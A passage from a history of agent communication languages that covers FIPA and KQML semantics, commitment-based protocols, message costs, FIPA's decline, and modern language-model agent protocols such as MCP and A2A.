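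This definition of knowledge requires φ to be true at the present moment, among others, so an agent can know only what is true. A warehouse's agent that honestly passes on an outdated shipping date therefore breaks Wooldridge's rule, although it satisfies FIPA's. If a message is about something outside the sender's own variables, the tester must also model whatever determines it, which may include other companies' programs.

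In *Model Checking for Multiagent Systems* (2006), Wooldridge, Huget and colleagues automated a test of sincerity. They created MABLE, a C-like programming language in which agents store explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. A model checker, which explores every possible run of a program, then tests claims about the agents. In one example, an agent stores the beliefs that a is 10, b is 2 and c is 5, and sends one of them, picked at random, to another agent. The checker confirmed that whenever the agent reported that a was 10, it believed so. The same claim failed after Wooldridge and colleagues deleted the line that stored this belief and let the agent send messages without checking its beliefs. When a claim fails, the checker produces a run that violates it, so the developer can see why.

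MABLE shows that sincerity can be tested when the tester has the code and the programmer has labelled the beliefs. It could still miss fraud, because a developer could have an agent base its decisions on one set of variables and store a different set as "beliefs" for the checker to read. MABLE also works only for closed systems with a finite number of states. An agent cannot receive outside input while it runs, so developers have to model the outside world as another agent.

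Guerin and Pitt (2003) explain in *Verification and Compliance Testing* that the question matters in practice because owners who let agents enter legally binding contracts, for example in electronic markets, need a way to verify what the agents do. A company can use a tool like MABLE on its own agents before it releases them, but its customers see only the messages, so they need rules that refer to what they can observe.

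### What mental states are still good for

Jeremy Pitt and Abe Mamdani argue in *A Protocol-Based Semantics for an Agent Communication Language* (1999) that beliefs and intentions have fundamental limitations as the official meaning of messages, and they define meaning through protocols instead. They still use beliefs and intentions to connect what an agent "thinks" about a message with what it "does" in response. They therefore distinguish normative specifications, which bind every agent, from informative ones, which guide developers.

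On this view, FIPA's formulas are good design advice, but FIPA should not have made them compulsory. In its example of the scheduler and the robot, the binding rule would be that the robot must answer the request with *agree* or *refuse*. The formula for *agree*, under which the robot agrees only when it intends to deliver the box, would be advice to the developer.

Protocols do not specify which kinds of misconduct a tester should look for. In *Logic-based Agent Communication Protocols*, Endriss, Maudet and colleagues call conformance to a protocol a central issue for agents that negotiate in open societies, and distinguish several levels of it. An agent conforms weakly if it never sends a message that the protocol forbids. An agent that sends nothing passes this test, so a stricter level also requires the agent to reply whenever the protocol calls for a reply.

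Mentalist semantics is strongest in explaining how an agent decides whether to send a message, to whom, and with what content. Protocols list the agent's options and obligations set the consequences of each, but neither explains why an agent would want to ask a question in the first place. Under FIPA's definitions, the retailer's agent asks about Friday because an answer would give it a belief that it needs and doesn't have.

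They also help in situations that no protocol designer foresaw. Smith and Cohen treated communicative acts as ways for agents to build, maintain and disband teams. If one member learns on Monday that the team's lorry has broken down, the joint goal gives that member a reason to tell the others at once. An agent that tracks only its obligations might say nothing until it misses the deadline on Friday.

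Belief also helps determine whether a statement is a lie. A false report may be a mistake, and a true one may have been an attempt to deceive. An account of communication that ignored beliefs could not distinguish an honest mistake from an attempt to deceive. Mentalist semantics therefore suits the design of a single agent or a cooperative team, but it is much less useful to a retailer trying to recover its money.

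### Putting commitments in place of beliefs

Singh's alternative kept message types such as *inform* and *promise*, but defined them by what the sender takes responsibility for. He drew on the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that a speaker implicitly claims three things: that the statement is true, that the speaker is sincere, and that the speaker is justified in making it. Listeners can challenge any of these claims. Singh turned them into commitments:

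| Message | Truth | Sincerity | Justification |
|---|---|---|---|
| *inform* p | The sender commits to p being true | The sender commits to believing p | The sender commits to having grounds for p |
| *promise* p | The sender commits to p coming about | The sender commits to intending p | The sender commits to being able to bring p about |
| *request* p | The receiver is to commit to p coming about | The receiver is to commit to intending p | The sender commits to the receiver having agreed to take such requests |

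Belief and intention remain in the table, but the sender now answers for them. This resembles Searle's solution for insincere promises, in which the speaker takes responsibility for having the intention. A sender can break the commitment to be sincere without anybody noticing, and Singh acknowledged that agents in open systems cannot safely determine whether another agent is sincere. Sometimes the messages provide evidence. If the warehouse's agent tells one retailer that Friday's lorry is full and a moment later offers another retailer space on it, the agent has probably lied to one of them. Singh also suggested rules that make honesty observable, such as a marketplace requiring a seller to quote every buyer the same price within a given period.

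The row for requests raises the problem of Austin's castaways, since the retailer's agent cannot put another agent under an obligation by sending it a request. Singh noted that the receiver normally has to accept first, unless it already has a standing commitment to do as the sender asks. In *Operational Specification of a Commitment-Based Agent Communication Language* (2002), Nicoletta Fornara and Marco Colombetti made acceptance part of the definition of a request. A request creates an "unset" commitment for the receiver, which has no force until the receiver accepts it and is cancelled if the receiver refuses.

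In 2002, Pınar Yolum and Singh defined whole protocols by specifying how each message changes the agents' commitments. A conventional protocol fixes the order of messages, but theirs allowed any sequence that leaves no commitment unfulfilled at the end. In one of their examples, the NetBill system for selling digital goods, the customer normally asks for a quote, accepts it, receives the goods and pays. Under their approach, the merchant can also send the goods first as a trial offer, without any change to the protocol. Winograd and Flores had described office work in terms of requests and promises, but Yolum and Singh gave programs rules for reasoning about them.

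### An offer from beginning to end

Later work on commitments commonly writes them with four parts:

C(debtor, creditor, antecedent, consequent)

The debtor commits to the creditor that if the antecedent becomes true, the debtor will see to it that the consequent does too. Suppose the warehouse's agent W sends the retailer's agent R an offer to ship order 417 by the end of Friday if R pays $90 by the end of Wednesday. The offer creates this commitment:

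C(W, R, R pays $90 by Wednesday, order 417 leaves by Friday)

What happens next depends on what the two sides do:

| Event | Effect on the commitment |
|---|---|
| W sends the offer on Monday | Created. W does not have to ship anything yet |
| Wednesday passes without a payment | Expired. Nobody has broken a promise |
| R pays on Tuesday | Detached. W now has an unconditional duty to ship by Friday |
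| The order leaves on Thursday | Discharged. W has kept its promise |
| R has paid, and Friday passes without a shipment | Violated |
| R tells W that it no longer needs the order | Released. W no longer has to ship |

Detachment turns C(W, R, p, q) into C(W, R, ⊤, q) once p is true, where ⊤ is a condition that always holds. Discharge removes the commitment once q is true.

The deadlines are essential. Singh's formula for *promise* requires only that the content come true at some point in the future. If the warehouse's agent had promised to ship the order "eventually", no observer could ever establish that it had broken the promise, because it might still ship the order later.

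In this example, W's commitment binds only W. If W ships on Monday, before any payment, it has kept its promise, but R owes nothing because R has not promised anything. W can protect itself by first getting R to commit to pay if the order ships. With both commitments in place, either side can safely go first, provided the other keeps its word. But if each waits for the other, neither duty becomes unconditional, and the deal fails without either side violating a commitment.

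An observer can work out the state of the offer from the messages, the bank's record of the payment and the carrier's record of the shipment, without seeing either company's code. It makes no difference whether W meant to ship when it sent the offer. A seller can also repeat "so the price is $5", since repeating a commitment does no harm and may make the record clearer.

### False statements and missing penalties

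Commitments work less well for statements of fact. If W informs R of p, W commits to p being true, and finding a violation requires evidence about p. The carrier's records may be enough to check "order 417 left on Thursday", but there may be no evidence outside the warehouse about "we cannot go below $90", in which case the lie from the bargaining example goes undetected under commitment semantics, as it did under FIPA's. Vickrey's auction handles that lie better because it removes the incentive to tell it.

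A semantics based on commitments also doesn't distinguish an honest mistake from a deliberate lie if both produce the same false statement. This may be fair for compensation, since the retailer loses as much either way, but a retailer deciding whether to use the warehouse again would want to know which it was.

Even a violation that everyone can see changes little unless it has consequences. Suppose the warehouse's agent can win an extra order worth $20 in profit by falsely promising delivery on Friday, and the penalty for a broken promise is $50. If the agent has to pay the penalty with probability q, its expected gain is 20 − 50q dollars, so lying is profitable whenever q is below 40 per cent. The value of q may be close to 1 for a missed delivery, but it is close to 0 for a lie about the lowest acceptable price. A commitment backed by a penalty is not cheap talk in Crawford and Sobel's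 sense, because the sender can lose something by making it.

Someone still has to impose the penalty, so Singh's version of a commitment also names a context, the group in which the two agents deal with each other, such as a marketplace. The group can have rules, which Singh calls metacommitments, about what an agent owes if it cancels or breaks a commitment. Commitment semantics makes it possible to identify a broken commitment, but to enforce its rules the marketplace must also know who its members are and be able to penalize them. The rules have little force if the owner of an expelled agent can register it again the next day under a new name.

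### From the 2013 manifesto to commitments in code

Labrou, Finin and Peng complained in 1999 that questions of semantics had "monopolized the debate", but the dispute continued for more than a decade afterwards.

In 2013, nine researchers, including Singh, Yolum, Colombetti and Fornara, reviewed the field in *Research Directions in Agent Communication*, which became known as the agent communication manifesto. They broadly agreed that agents in open systems need messages with a public meaning, against which others can check their conduct. They disagreed about how to provide that meaning, including how much commitments can explain without a wider account of institutions and the powers these give their members. None of the nine had helped write Arcol's definitions, so the manifesto shows agreement among the critics of mentalist semantics more than a settlement between the two sides.

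Singh and others also developed simpler ways to specify protocols. In his 2011 Blindingly Simple Protocol Language, a designer lists what information an agent must have before it can send a message and what information the message adds. An offer might add a price for order 417, and an acceptance might require that price. An agent can send a message as soon as it has the required information, so no central program has to sequence the messages. Only one message can set the price for a given order, so an order cannot end up with two different prices.

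In 2025, Amit Chopra, Matteo Baldoni, Samuel Christie and Singh presented Azorus, which combines such protocols with commitments and is designed for agents programmed in terms of beliefs and intentions. An agent's beliefs and intentions guide its own decisions, while its commitments record what it owes to others. Pitt and Mamdani had proposed a similar division of work in 1999.

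## Costs, deployments and decline, 2000–2015

The standards also assumed that sending and reading a message takes few resources. This assumption drew far less attention than the question of whether a receiver could trust a message, which researchers were still debating.

FIPA's relevance conditions come closest, in either language, to a rule about economy. An agent may not use *inform* to tell another agent something it thinks the other already knows, in keeping with Grice's maxims of quantity and relation. But this condition applies regardless of the resources a message uses, and it doesn't limit the message's length. If the retailer's agent asks about order 417, the warehouse's agent may reply with the dates of all ten thousand orders in its records if it thinks the retailer's agent doesn't already know them.

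A FIPA message also has no field for a price or a budget. *FIPA The Foundation for Intelligent, Physical Agents* (Greenwood, 2004) lists 13 message elements, and only *reply-by*, a deadline for the answer, sets a limit. The envelope, which holds delivery information, can state the message's size in bytes, but the receiver cannot use it to set a maximum. If the retailer's agent subscribes to an arrival time that the warehouse recalculates every minute, it may receive 1,440 messages a day. To be notified only of delays of more than an hour, it has to write that condition into the content, in terms that the warehouse's agent can interpret.

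### What a message is worth

Outside the standards, some researchers had already put a price on talking. Gmytrasiewicz, Durfee and Wehe (1991), in *The Utility of Communication in Coordinating Intelligent Agents*, showed how an agent can calculate whether a message would raise or lower its expected utility, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. This was a year before the first overview of KQML. Gmytrasiewicz and Durfee (2001), in *Rational Communication in Multi-Agent Environments*, define the value of a message M to its sender as

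U(M) = expected utility of the sender's best action after M − expected utility of its best action without M

The agent sends the most valuable message, but only if its value exceeds the cost of sending it. A message about the temperature of Alpha Centauri has no value to two agents assembling a bicycle, because it would not change what either does.

In the main example, two robots collect information. An observation is worth 2 from the first point and 4 from the second. The first robot values what both robots observe but subtracts only its own travel costs, 1 to the first point and 2 to the second. Trees stand between the second robot and the second point.

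1. The first robot thinks there is only a 10 per cent chance that the other can see the second point. It expects the other to stay put, so its best plan is to go to the second point itself, for 4 − 2 = 2.
2. If it tells the other robot about the second point, the other will go there. The first robot can then take the first point, for 2 + 4 − 1 = 5.
3. The message is therefore worth 5 − 2 = 3.

Now suppose only one tree is in the way, and the first robot is 99 per cent sure that the other can see the second point. It already expects a payoff of 4.96, so the message would add only 0.04. If sending a message reduces the payoff by 0.1, the robot should not send it. But if the other robot then reports that it cannot see through the tree, the first robot's expected payoff falls to 2, and telling the other robot about the point would add 3 − 0.1 = 2.9. A selfish robot thus has a reason to answer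 a question even though no protocol requires it to.

FIPA's rule works differently in the single-tree case. It forbids *inform* only if the sender believes that the receiver already has a view, and a sender that is only 99 per cent sure does not quite believe this. The first robot could therefore send a message whose cost exceeds its benefit, because the rule is all-or-nothing and does not weigh the small chance that a message will be useful against the cost of sending it.

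Gmytrasiewicz and Durfee also compared their method with human judgment. They gave 32 engineering students four scenarios in which two missile batteries have to divide the targets. The students could choose silence or one of five messages, such as "I'll intercept missile A". In each of the first three scenarios, between 22 and 27 students picked the message the method ranked first. However, the method needs a lot of information. The sender must have payoffs for itself and the receiver, probabilities for what the receiver knows, and an estimate of what the receiver expects the sender to do.

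Agents that share all their goals need less information about each other's motives, but they still have to decide when to speak. The theory of joint intentions, which Smith and Cohen used for their account of messages, requires a team member who learns that the team has reached its goal to make sure that everyone knows. Pynadath and Tambe (2011), in *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem*, an article first published in 2002, object that the theory ignores what this costs. Tambe's earlier teamwork program, STEAM, had a simple rule for it. An agent announces that the goal has been reached only if

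τ · C_mt > C_c

where τ is the probability that some members will otherwise fail to notice, C_mt is the cost if they carry on regardless, and C_c is the cost of the message. Suppose two warehouse robots are looking for a missing pallet and one finds it. If there is a 30 per cent chance that the other will go on searching, at a cost of $20, silence costs $6 on average. The first robot should send the message if it costs less than that.

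STEAM's rule is quick to apply, but Pynadath and Tambe found that it leads to unnecessary messages in a wide range of settings. Their own rule compares the message's cost with what the team would lose by not sending it, across all possible sequences of states and observations. The number of sequences grows exponentially with the number of time steps, so deciding whether to send a message can take far more resources than sending it. With ten combinations of state and observation at each step, looking ten steps ahead can mean considering ten billion sequences.

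Pynadath and Tambe also proved that if messages are free and the team members have the same goals, no policy does better than one under which every member truthfully reports everything it observes. The team can then plan as if it were a single agent, which puts the planning problem in a much easier complexity class. KQML and FIPA ACL had no comparable rule for choosing among true and relevant messages, but they would not have needed one under these two conditions.

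### Bytes over a slow link

Around 2000, the most visible practical problem with agent messages was the time they took to send over a mobile phone connection. To reduce it, FIPA (2000) developed a compact encoding that assigned a one-byte code to each message type, such as 08 for *inform* and 13 for *request* (in hexadecimal), and to each standard parameter. It packed two digits of a number into each byte. Sender and receiver could also keep a table of words they had already used, so that a long agent name took only one or two bytes the next time. The encoding left the content of the message unchanged.

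In *Efficient Agent Communication in Wireless Environments*, Helin and Laukkanen compared this encoding, which they had designed, with the alternatives. The table gives the size in bytes of the same message and of a typical envelope in each encoding.

| Encoding | Message | Envelope |
|---|---|---|
| FIPA bit-efficient | 175 | 179 |
| Binary XML with short codes | 195 | 262 |
| FIPA plain text | 351 | not measured |
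| FIPA XML | 638 | 671 |
| Java object | 1,408 | 1,694 |

XML, which Labrou and Finin had recommended because it made programmers' work easier, took up nearly twice as much space as plain text. The compact bit-efficient format did not take longer to process. On a 366 MHz laptop, a program read a bit-efficient message in about 16 milliseconds and the text version in about 25.

Speed also depended on how the agents used the connection. On a link with a 300-millisecond delay in each direction, opening a new connection took about 600 milliseconds before any of the message was sent. Java's standard method for calls between machines, which many agent platforms used internally, took more than ten seconds for one short question and answer at 9,600 bits per second. Helin and Laukkanen also estimated the traffic from a contract net in which an agent on a phone invites ten bids. With two-kilobyte messages,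 the exchange would send more than 60 kilobytes over the phone link, which would take over a minute.

One suggestion was for the phone's agent to appoint a representative on the fixed network to collect the bids. FIPA also defined a shorter protocol, *fipa-propose*, for slow links. It leaves out the call for proposals and the final report, so one agent proposes to do something and the other accepts or rejects the proposal.

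Wireless costs were a good reason to choose a different encoding but not much of a reason to abandon speech acts, because engineers could make messages smaller without changing what they meant. In the compact format, the performative took up one byte. The content was harder to shrink. Compression saved nothing on a routine 222-byte expression in FIPA's SL, although it nearly halved a longer one.

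### Why agents seldom ran the logic

The formal semantics would have taken a lot of computing time if agents had used it. For each incoming *inform*, an agent would have had to reason about what the sender believes and intends, in a logic with no general decision procedure. Artimis showed that a restricted version could be fast enough, but developers first had to build an inference engine and express the application's knowledge in the same logic.

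Most developers used a much simpler method, in which an agent read the performative and the conversation label and then called the code its programmer had written for that case. JADE's documentation describes its *ACLMessage* class as compliant with FIPA's specification of message structure. This class stores the performative, the content and the other parameters, and a companion class selects messages that fit a given pattern. Neither class checks whether the sender believes the content, so JADE will deliver an *inform* containing a random number.

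Labrou and Finin had made the same observation about earlier ACL software, which handled parsing and delivery and left the meaning to the application. Labrou and colleagues add that even a programmer who tried to implement the theory would produce something that differed from it, probably in unpredictable ways. These are experienced developers' impressions rather than a count of systems, but they fit the design of JADE, and in ordinary use the performative was a label with an agreed explanation in English.

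One exception came in the mid-2000s, when researchers at France Télécom, where Arcol had originated, wrote an add-on for JADE that interpreted messages according to FIPA's formal definitions. The feature came only as an add-on, several years after JADE itself, which suggests that few projects had felt the need for it.

### Agreeing on the terms

The most expensive part of the work was agreeing on what the content of messages meant, and people had to do this themselves. Suppose a warehouse's agent tells a retailer's agent that "order 417 ships on Friday". The ACL marks the message as an assertion, but both sides still need to know what it asserts. The warehouse may count an order as shipped when it leaves the shelf, and the retailer only when the carrier has collected it. If they are in different time zones, they may disagree about when Friday starts and ends. If half the goods leave on Friday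 and the rest on Monday, one database may record a single shipment and the other may record two.

To write an ontology, the two companies must find such differences, choose a definition for each term and state how the terms relate. Each company's programmers must then connect the definitions to their own database, and redo part of this work when either business changes. With many companies, a definition that suits one pair may not suit another.

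Software helped with the clerical work of building ontologies. Labrou and colleagues describe tools built around Ontolingua that let groups in different places assemble an ontology from existing modules, check it for contradictions and publish it. Later, JADE developers could create an ontology in a graphical editor and generate the Java classes from it. But a consistency check will not reveal that two companies use "shipped" for different events, because each definition is consistent by itself.

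Greenwood notes that the ontology named in a FIPA message applied to every term in its content, and lists support for several ontologies as future work. A message about both shipping and payment therefore needed one ontology that covered both subjects, even if different groups had already written a good ontology for each.

Companies did agree on shared vocabularies when they had enough to gain. From 1998, electronics manufacturers and their suppliers worked through a consortium called RosettaNet to develop shared dictionaries and message sequences for placing and changing orders. One of its standard exchanges was a request for a purchase order, which is a clear example of a speech act. But once these companies had agreed on the form, vocabulary and expected replies for each exchange, they had little use for a general language that would also let their programs exchange messages on other subjects.

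### JADE, Agentcities and industrial systems

As of spring 1998, Labrou and colleagues knew of no published, deployed system that claimed to use FIPA ACL. The projects they describe all used some variety of KQML. Infosleuth, for example, combined information from different databases, and CIIMPLEX dealt with planning and scheduling in manufacturing. The projects' users wanted FIPA to add KQML's performatives for finding other agents through a facilitator. By 2002, FIPA's library had two acts for passing messages on, and separate protocols covered brokering and recruiting.

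JADE did more than any other platform to spread FIPA ACL. Telecom Italia's laboratory released it as open-source software in 2000. The laboratory was formerly CSELT, where Chiariglione had conceived FIPA. JADE gave developers much of what each KQML project had had to build for itself. As Greenwood explains, a FIPA platform has a "white pages" service that records the agents on it and a "yellow pages" service, the directory facilitator, where agents advertise what they can do. An agent registers by sending a request. Its entry can list the protocols and ontologies it uses, and can expire after a set time so that the directory does not fill up with agents that have disappeared.

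The Agentcities project tried to connect such platforms into a permanent public network. With European Union funding from 2001, universities and companies ran dozens of platforms, each representing a city and hosting agents for local services such as restaurants and hotels. In a typical demonstration, an agent planned an evening out by combining the services of several others. This was a more realistic test than most of KQML's, because different organisations ran the agents over the open internet and their directories let newcomers join. However, the participants were research partners who could agree on ontologies, and nobody's income depended on the bookings. The network did not become a commercial market, and it wound down after the funding ended.

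Companies did use agents, mostly inside systems they controlled. Telecom Italia extended JADE with support for workflows and used it to help manage equipment in its broadband network. A survey by Jörg Müller and Klaus Fischer, published in 2014, collected 152 applications of multiagent technology and concluded that the field had succeeded mainly in niche markets. They also thought that people underestimated its influence, because many products that used the technology were not advertised as doing so. Their count includes systems that never sent a FIPA message, so it is only an upper limit on how many of the collected applications used an ACL.

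A company that owns every agent in a system has little reason to care whether other companies' agents could understand them. It can use *request* and *inform* as convenient labels and define everything else itself. JADE's popularity shows that developers found FIPA's message format and directories useful, but it is much weaker evidence that the language worked between companies, which was its main purpose.

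### FIPA joins the IEEE

FIPA was never a large organisation. It had 56 members in 17 countries in January 2000 and, by Greenwood's count, 60 at its peak. By 2004 it had finished its core standards, and its remaining work covered modelling, methods, semantics, services and security.

In March 2005, FIPA's members voted unanimously to join the IEEE Computer Society, a professional body for computing. The society accepted FIPA as its eleventh standards committee on 8 June. FIPA said it made the move because agents needed to work with other kinds of software, so their standards belonged in a wider setting. The new committee did not produce a successor to FIPA ACL. A later version of FIPA's home page, with a 2022 copyright notice, describes the organization as "currently not active". The standards remain free to download.

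By 2005, programmers had another way to connect software across companies. Web services, which Microsoft, IBM and others promoted from about 2000, exchanged XML messages in the SOAP format. A company described its service's operations in a second format, WSDL, and could list the service in a public directory, UDDI. This arrangement closely resembled an ACL and its yellow pages, except that a web service performs a named operation and its designers did not have to describe it as having beliefs or intentions. Major software companies built these formats into their tools, whereas Labrou and colleagues had reported in 1999 that no major company had shown interest in ACLs and no internet standards body was working on them.

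To adapt, some agent researchers proposed sending ACL messages through web services, and JADE gained a gateway that offered agents' services as ordinary web services. The gateway made agents more useful to other programs, but those programs could use it without knowing any performatives.

Programmers then began to favour an even simpler kind of interface over web services. A program requests a web address, much as a browser does, and receives a short piece of structured data. Amazon offered both kinds of interface, and the publisher Tim O'Reilly reported in 2003 that the simple one accounted for 85 per cent of the use. A programmer could try it out in a browser within minutes. These interfaces still had a small set of message types, because HTTP, the web's protocol, defines requests by what the client is asking the server to do, such as read something (GET), store it (PUT) or delete it (DELETE).

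### Weighing the explanations

The formal semantics was hard to understand and impossible to check from outside, but most developers could ignore it, and did, so it cannot have stopped them from building agents. Its effect was more indirect. Labrou and colleagues complained that the debate about semantics had crowded out practical matters such as naming and registration, and a company had no way to confirm that a supplier's agents fully met the standard. A better semantics might have made FIPA ACL more attractive for trade between companies, but only if they had wanted to trade through agents.

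Labrou and Finin put more weight on the missing infrastructure, which probably slowed KQML down in the 1990s. But it does not explain what happened after 2002, because FIPA and JADE had given developers a naming scheme, directories and a shared message format, and the languages still did not spread far beyond research and private systems.

The work of writing ontologies explains more of the decline, because agents from different companies could not do business without shared terms. Companies that switched to web interfaces still had to define terms, but they no longer had to agree on them. Amazon published its own and left other companies' programmers to adapt. This avoided the slowest step, reaching a consensus, but required separate programming for every service. An ACL would have saved that effort only for agents that dealt with many unfamiliar services.

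Few companies had such agents. Companies mostly traded with partners they already knew, under contracts negotiated by people, and their programmers could agree on an interface at the same time. Labrou and colleagues had seen a similar problem among researchers. They blamed the failure of KQML systems to work together mainly on "a lack of a real motivation", since no research group gained anything by making its agents compatible with another group's.

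The history of UDDI counts against the opposite explanation, that open markets for agents failed to appear because no language was good enough. IBM, Microsoft and SAP ran public UDDI directories in which companies could find new trading partners' services. They had far more money and better tools than FIPA ever had, but they closed the directories in January 2006. If the obstacle had been specific to speech acts, a directory of ordinary web services should have done better.

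The lack of open markets therefore seems to be the most important cause, and the easier alternatives explain why developers did not adopt an ACL for their private systems either. A company connecting two known programs could use a web request and a page of documentation instead. Participants rarely mentioned the cost of messages in their explanations, except in the work on wireless links. FIPA gave up its independence in 2005, fifteen years before OpenAI began selling access to a language model by the token.

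## Language-model agents return to natural language, 2023–2026

Unlike an agent built to FIPA's standards, a language-model agent can act on an ordinary sentence, such as "Please ship order 417 on Friday, or tell me the earliest day you can". It also usually recognises "Could you ship order 417 on Friday?" as a request, whereas Allen's railway-clerk program had to search through possible plans to do this.

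Two companies can therefore let their agents exchange messages without first agreeing on a content language or an ontology, which used to take the most work. The companies may still mean different things by "shipped", but they no longer have to find every such difference before the first message.

### The first conversations, 2023

In March 2023, researchers at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology released CAMEL, in which two copies of a language model worked on a task by talking to each other. One copy gave instructions and the other carried them out. For example, one played a stock trader who wanted a trading program, and the other played a Python programmer. The conversations sometimes went wrong in ways that KQML's designers never had to consider, with the agents swapping roles or continuing to thank each other and say goodbye.

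Microsoft's AutoGen, released later that year, let developers set up conversations among several agents, some of which could run code or pass on a person's reply. MetaGPT, also from 2023, gave agents software-company roles such as product manager, architect and engineer. These agents exchanged documents in set formats instead of chatting freely, so some structure returned to agent communication within months.

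None of these projects needed a public standard, because whoever set up a conversation normally wrote the prompts for every agent in it. Developers needed one when they wanted agents from different frameworks to work together. Each pairing then required its own integration code, as Rijo (2026) explains in *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)*.

### Protocols for tools and for agents

The AI company Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 to connect agents to tools and data. An MCP server lists its tools, each with a name, a description in plain language and a schema for its inputs. The model picks a tool and fills in the inputs. The program around the model then sends the call to the server, which returns the result. A tool is not an agent in the sense used here, because it does not decide whether to comply.

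Even so, the two sides can misunderstand each other. Yuan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Message Passing*, give the example of a tool called *book_flight*. Its schema can specify the inputs but cannot ensure that both sides mean the same thing by a booking. One side might think the tool only reserves a seat, for instance, while the other thinks it also pays for it.

Google announced the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which lets one agent hand work to another, on 9 April 2025 and donated it to the Linux Foundation that June. IBM merged its Agent Communication Protocol into A2A in August. According to Ghumare's *A2A v1.0 Builder's Guide Part 1*, the project released version 1.0 on 12 March 2026 and moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, which also hosts MCP, on 17 August. He warns that almost all guides from 2025, including his own, are now wrong about individual fields. By November 2026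 the stable version was 1.0.1.

Ecma International, which maintains the JavaScript standard, published the Natural Language Interaction Protocol (NLIP) in December 2025. A basic NLIP message has a format (such as text), a subformat (such as English), and the content. An agent can attach more content in other formats. NLIP covers people talking to agents as well as agents talking to each other, and it has no task life cycle as elaborate as A2A's.

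### One A2A exchange

Suppose the scheduler and the robot from FIPA's example used A2A to get box017 delivered.

1. The scheduler fetches the robot's agent card, a file at a fixed location on the robot's web domain. The card gives the robot's name, the addresses where it accepts messages, the ways to log in, and its skills. Each skill has a name, a description and some tags, and can include example prompts.
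2. The scheduler logs in and sends its message.
3. The robot can simply answer with a message. Here it creates a task instead, and returns the task's identifier and current state.
4. The robot cannot tell whether 12 and 19 are coordinates or an aisle and a shelf. It sets the task's state to "input required" and attaches a question. The scheduler answers in a new message that carries the same task identifier.
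5. The robot delivers the box, sets the state to "completed", and attaches an artifact, A2A's term for what a task produces. This could be a photograph of the box in place.

The scheduler can wait for the result, check on the task from time to time, or receive updates as they happen. Its message in step 2, in the form that Ghumare (2026) uses in *A2A v1.0*, would be:

```
{"message": {
    "messageId": "order567",
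    "role": "ROLE_USER",
    "parts": [
      {"text": "Please deliver box 017 to location (12, 19)."}
    ]}}
```

The table compares A2A's fields, as Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* defines them, with those of a FIPA request.

| FIPA *request* | A2A message | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Performative | No field; the text has to make clear what kind of act it is | Dropped |
| :sender | *role* shows only whether the message comes from the client or the server; the login identifies the client | Moved |
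| :receiver | The address on the agent card, so one agent per message | Moved |
| :content | *parts*, each with text, a file, a link to a file, or structured data | Kept, without a required language |
| :language | *media_type*, such as plain text or JSON | Kept for the format only |
| :ontology | No field | Dropped |
| :protocol | No field; every task uses the same set of states | Replaced |
| :reply-with, :in-reply-to | *message_id*, *task_id* and *context_id*, which groups related tasks | Kept and extended |
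| :reply-by | No field | Dropped |

The main addition is the task, which exists apart from the messages about it. Its states do much of the work of the replies in *fipa-request*:

| FIPA | A2A | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| *agree* | Submitted, then working | The robot acknowledges the task and starts on it, but does not state an intention to finish |
| *refuse* | Rejected | Covers an agent that can't do the task and one that won't |
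| *failure* | Failed | Very little |
| *inform* that the action is done | Completed | The result comes as an artifact |
| *cancel* | The *CancelTask* operation | Asks the robot to stop, where FIPA's act only reported that the scheduler no longer wanted the delivery |

Some of these changes are improvements, such as letting an agent reject a task just because its owner doesn't want to do it. A2A has no equivalent of a promise, however. An agent can write "I will deliver by Friday" in the text attached to a state, but the protocol doesn't record this as an obligation.

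A2A also leaves the receiver to classify a message, whereas a FIPA sender names its own act. The A2A sender only sends text, and the receiver shows how it took the message by answering directly or opening a task. The receiver also decides when the task is done. In Winograd and Flores's conversation for action, the requester then declares the work satisfactory or sends it back, but an A2A task marked "completed" accepts no further messages. A scheduler that finds the box in the wrong place therefore has to start a new task, which can refer to the old one.

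The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* makes no claims about agents' beliefs or intentions, so it avoids Singh's objection that nobody can check an agent's beliefs. Under its principle of "opaque execution", agents cooperate without sharing their internal thoughts or plans. An observer can check that a task never moves from "completed" to "working", much as Pitt and Mamdani wanted, but cannot tell from the task's state whether the box arrived.

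### Where performatives survive

*CancelTask* and *SubscribeToTask* name particular speech acts, and both closely resemble acts in FIPA's library. Other current designs label the message itself. In LOKA, a proposed protocol for agents that make decisions together, every message has a field for its type of intent, and agents send each other proposals and votes.

A2A also lets developers add the old labels. A message can carry arbitrary metadata, and an agent card can list extensions to the protocol and mark them as required. A marketplace could therefore define an extension in which every message is marked *inform*, *request* or *propose*, with free text as the content. Software around the models could then hold every proposal for a person's approval without interpreting its wording, and log who had proposed what. A sender could still mark a message *inform* and write an instruction in the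 text.

### What eighteen protocols leave out

Yuan and colleagues compared how much 18 protocols, including MCP, A2A and LOKA, help agents at three levels. The communication level covers message delivery, and the syntactic level covers message structure. At the semantic level, they checked whether each protocol helps agents clear up ambiguities, keep track of shared context and verify that an action matches what the sender meant.

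Their example is the instruction "Book a flight to Springfield". A human travel agent would ask whether the customer means Springfield, Illinois, or Springfield, Massachusetts. Most of the protocols can deliver the instruction and check its format, but they have no mechanism for asking that question.

Yuan and colleagues rate 13 of the protocols as fully specifying how messages travel. Only A2A, Agora and PXP clearly support clarification, and at least ten have little or no support for it. Shared context is better supported than the paper's summary suggests, with eight protocols rated as full, eight as partial and two as lacking it. The ratings are based mainly on specifications, and the paper describes the table as an interpretive summary rather than a ranking. CrowdES scores nothing in any of the nine columns, so it may not belong on a list of communication protocols.

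Yuan and colleagues give A2A full marks in eight columns and a partial mark for verification. The full mark for clarification is generous, and the paper is inconsistent on this point. An early passage lists A2A among the protocols that do not specify how agents should resolve ambiguity, while a later one uses the example of Springfield to show A2A resolving it. The specification's "input required" state gives the receiver a standard way to ask "Which Springfield?", but the receiver's model has to detect the ambiguity first. The specification's three layers are its data model, its operations and the ways to send them over a network, not the communication, syntactic and semantic layers that Yuan and colleagues describe.

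A2A's backers also differ about whether the protocol provides shared semantics. The Linux Foundation's press release *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) credits it with a "common semantic model". In the same release, Luca Muscariello, an engineer at Cisco, calls it "the syntactic layer" and sees richer semantics as future work. Muscariello's description fits the protocol's fields better.

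### Is plain language enough?

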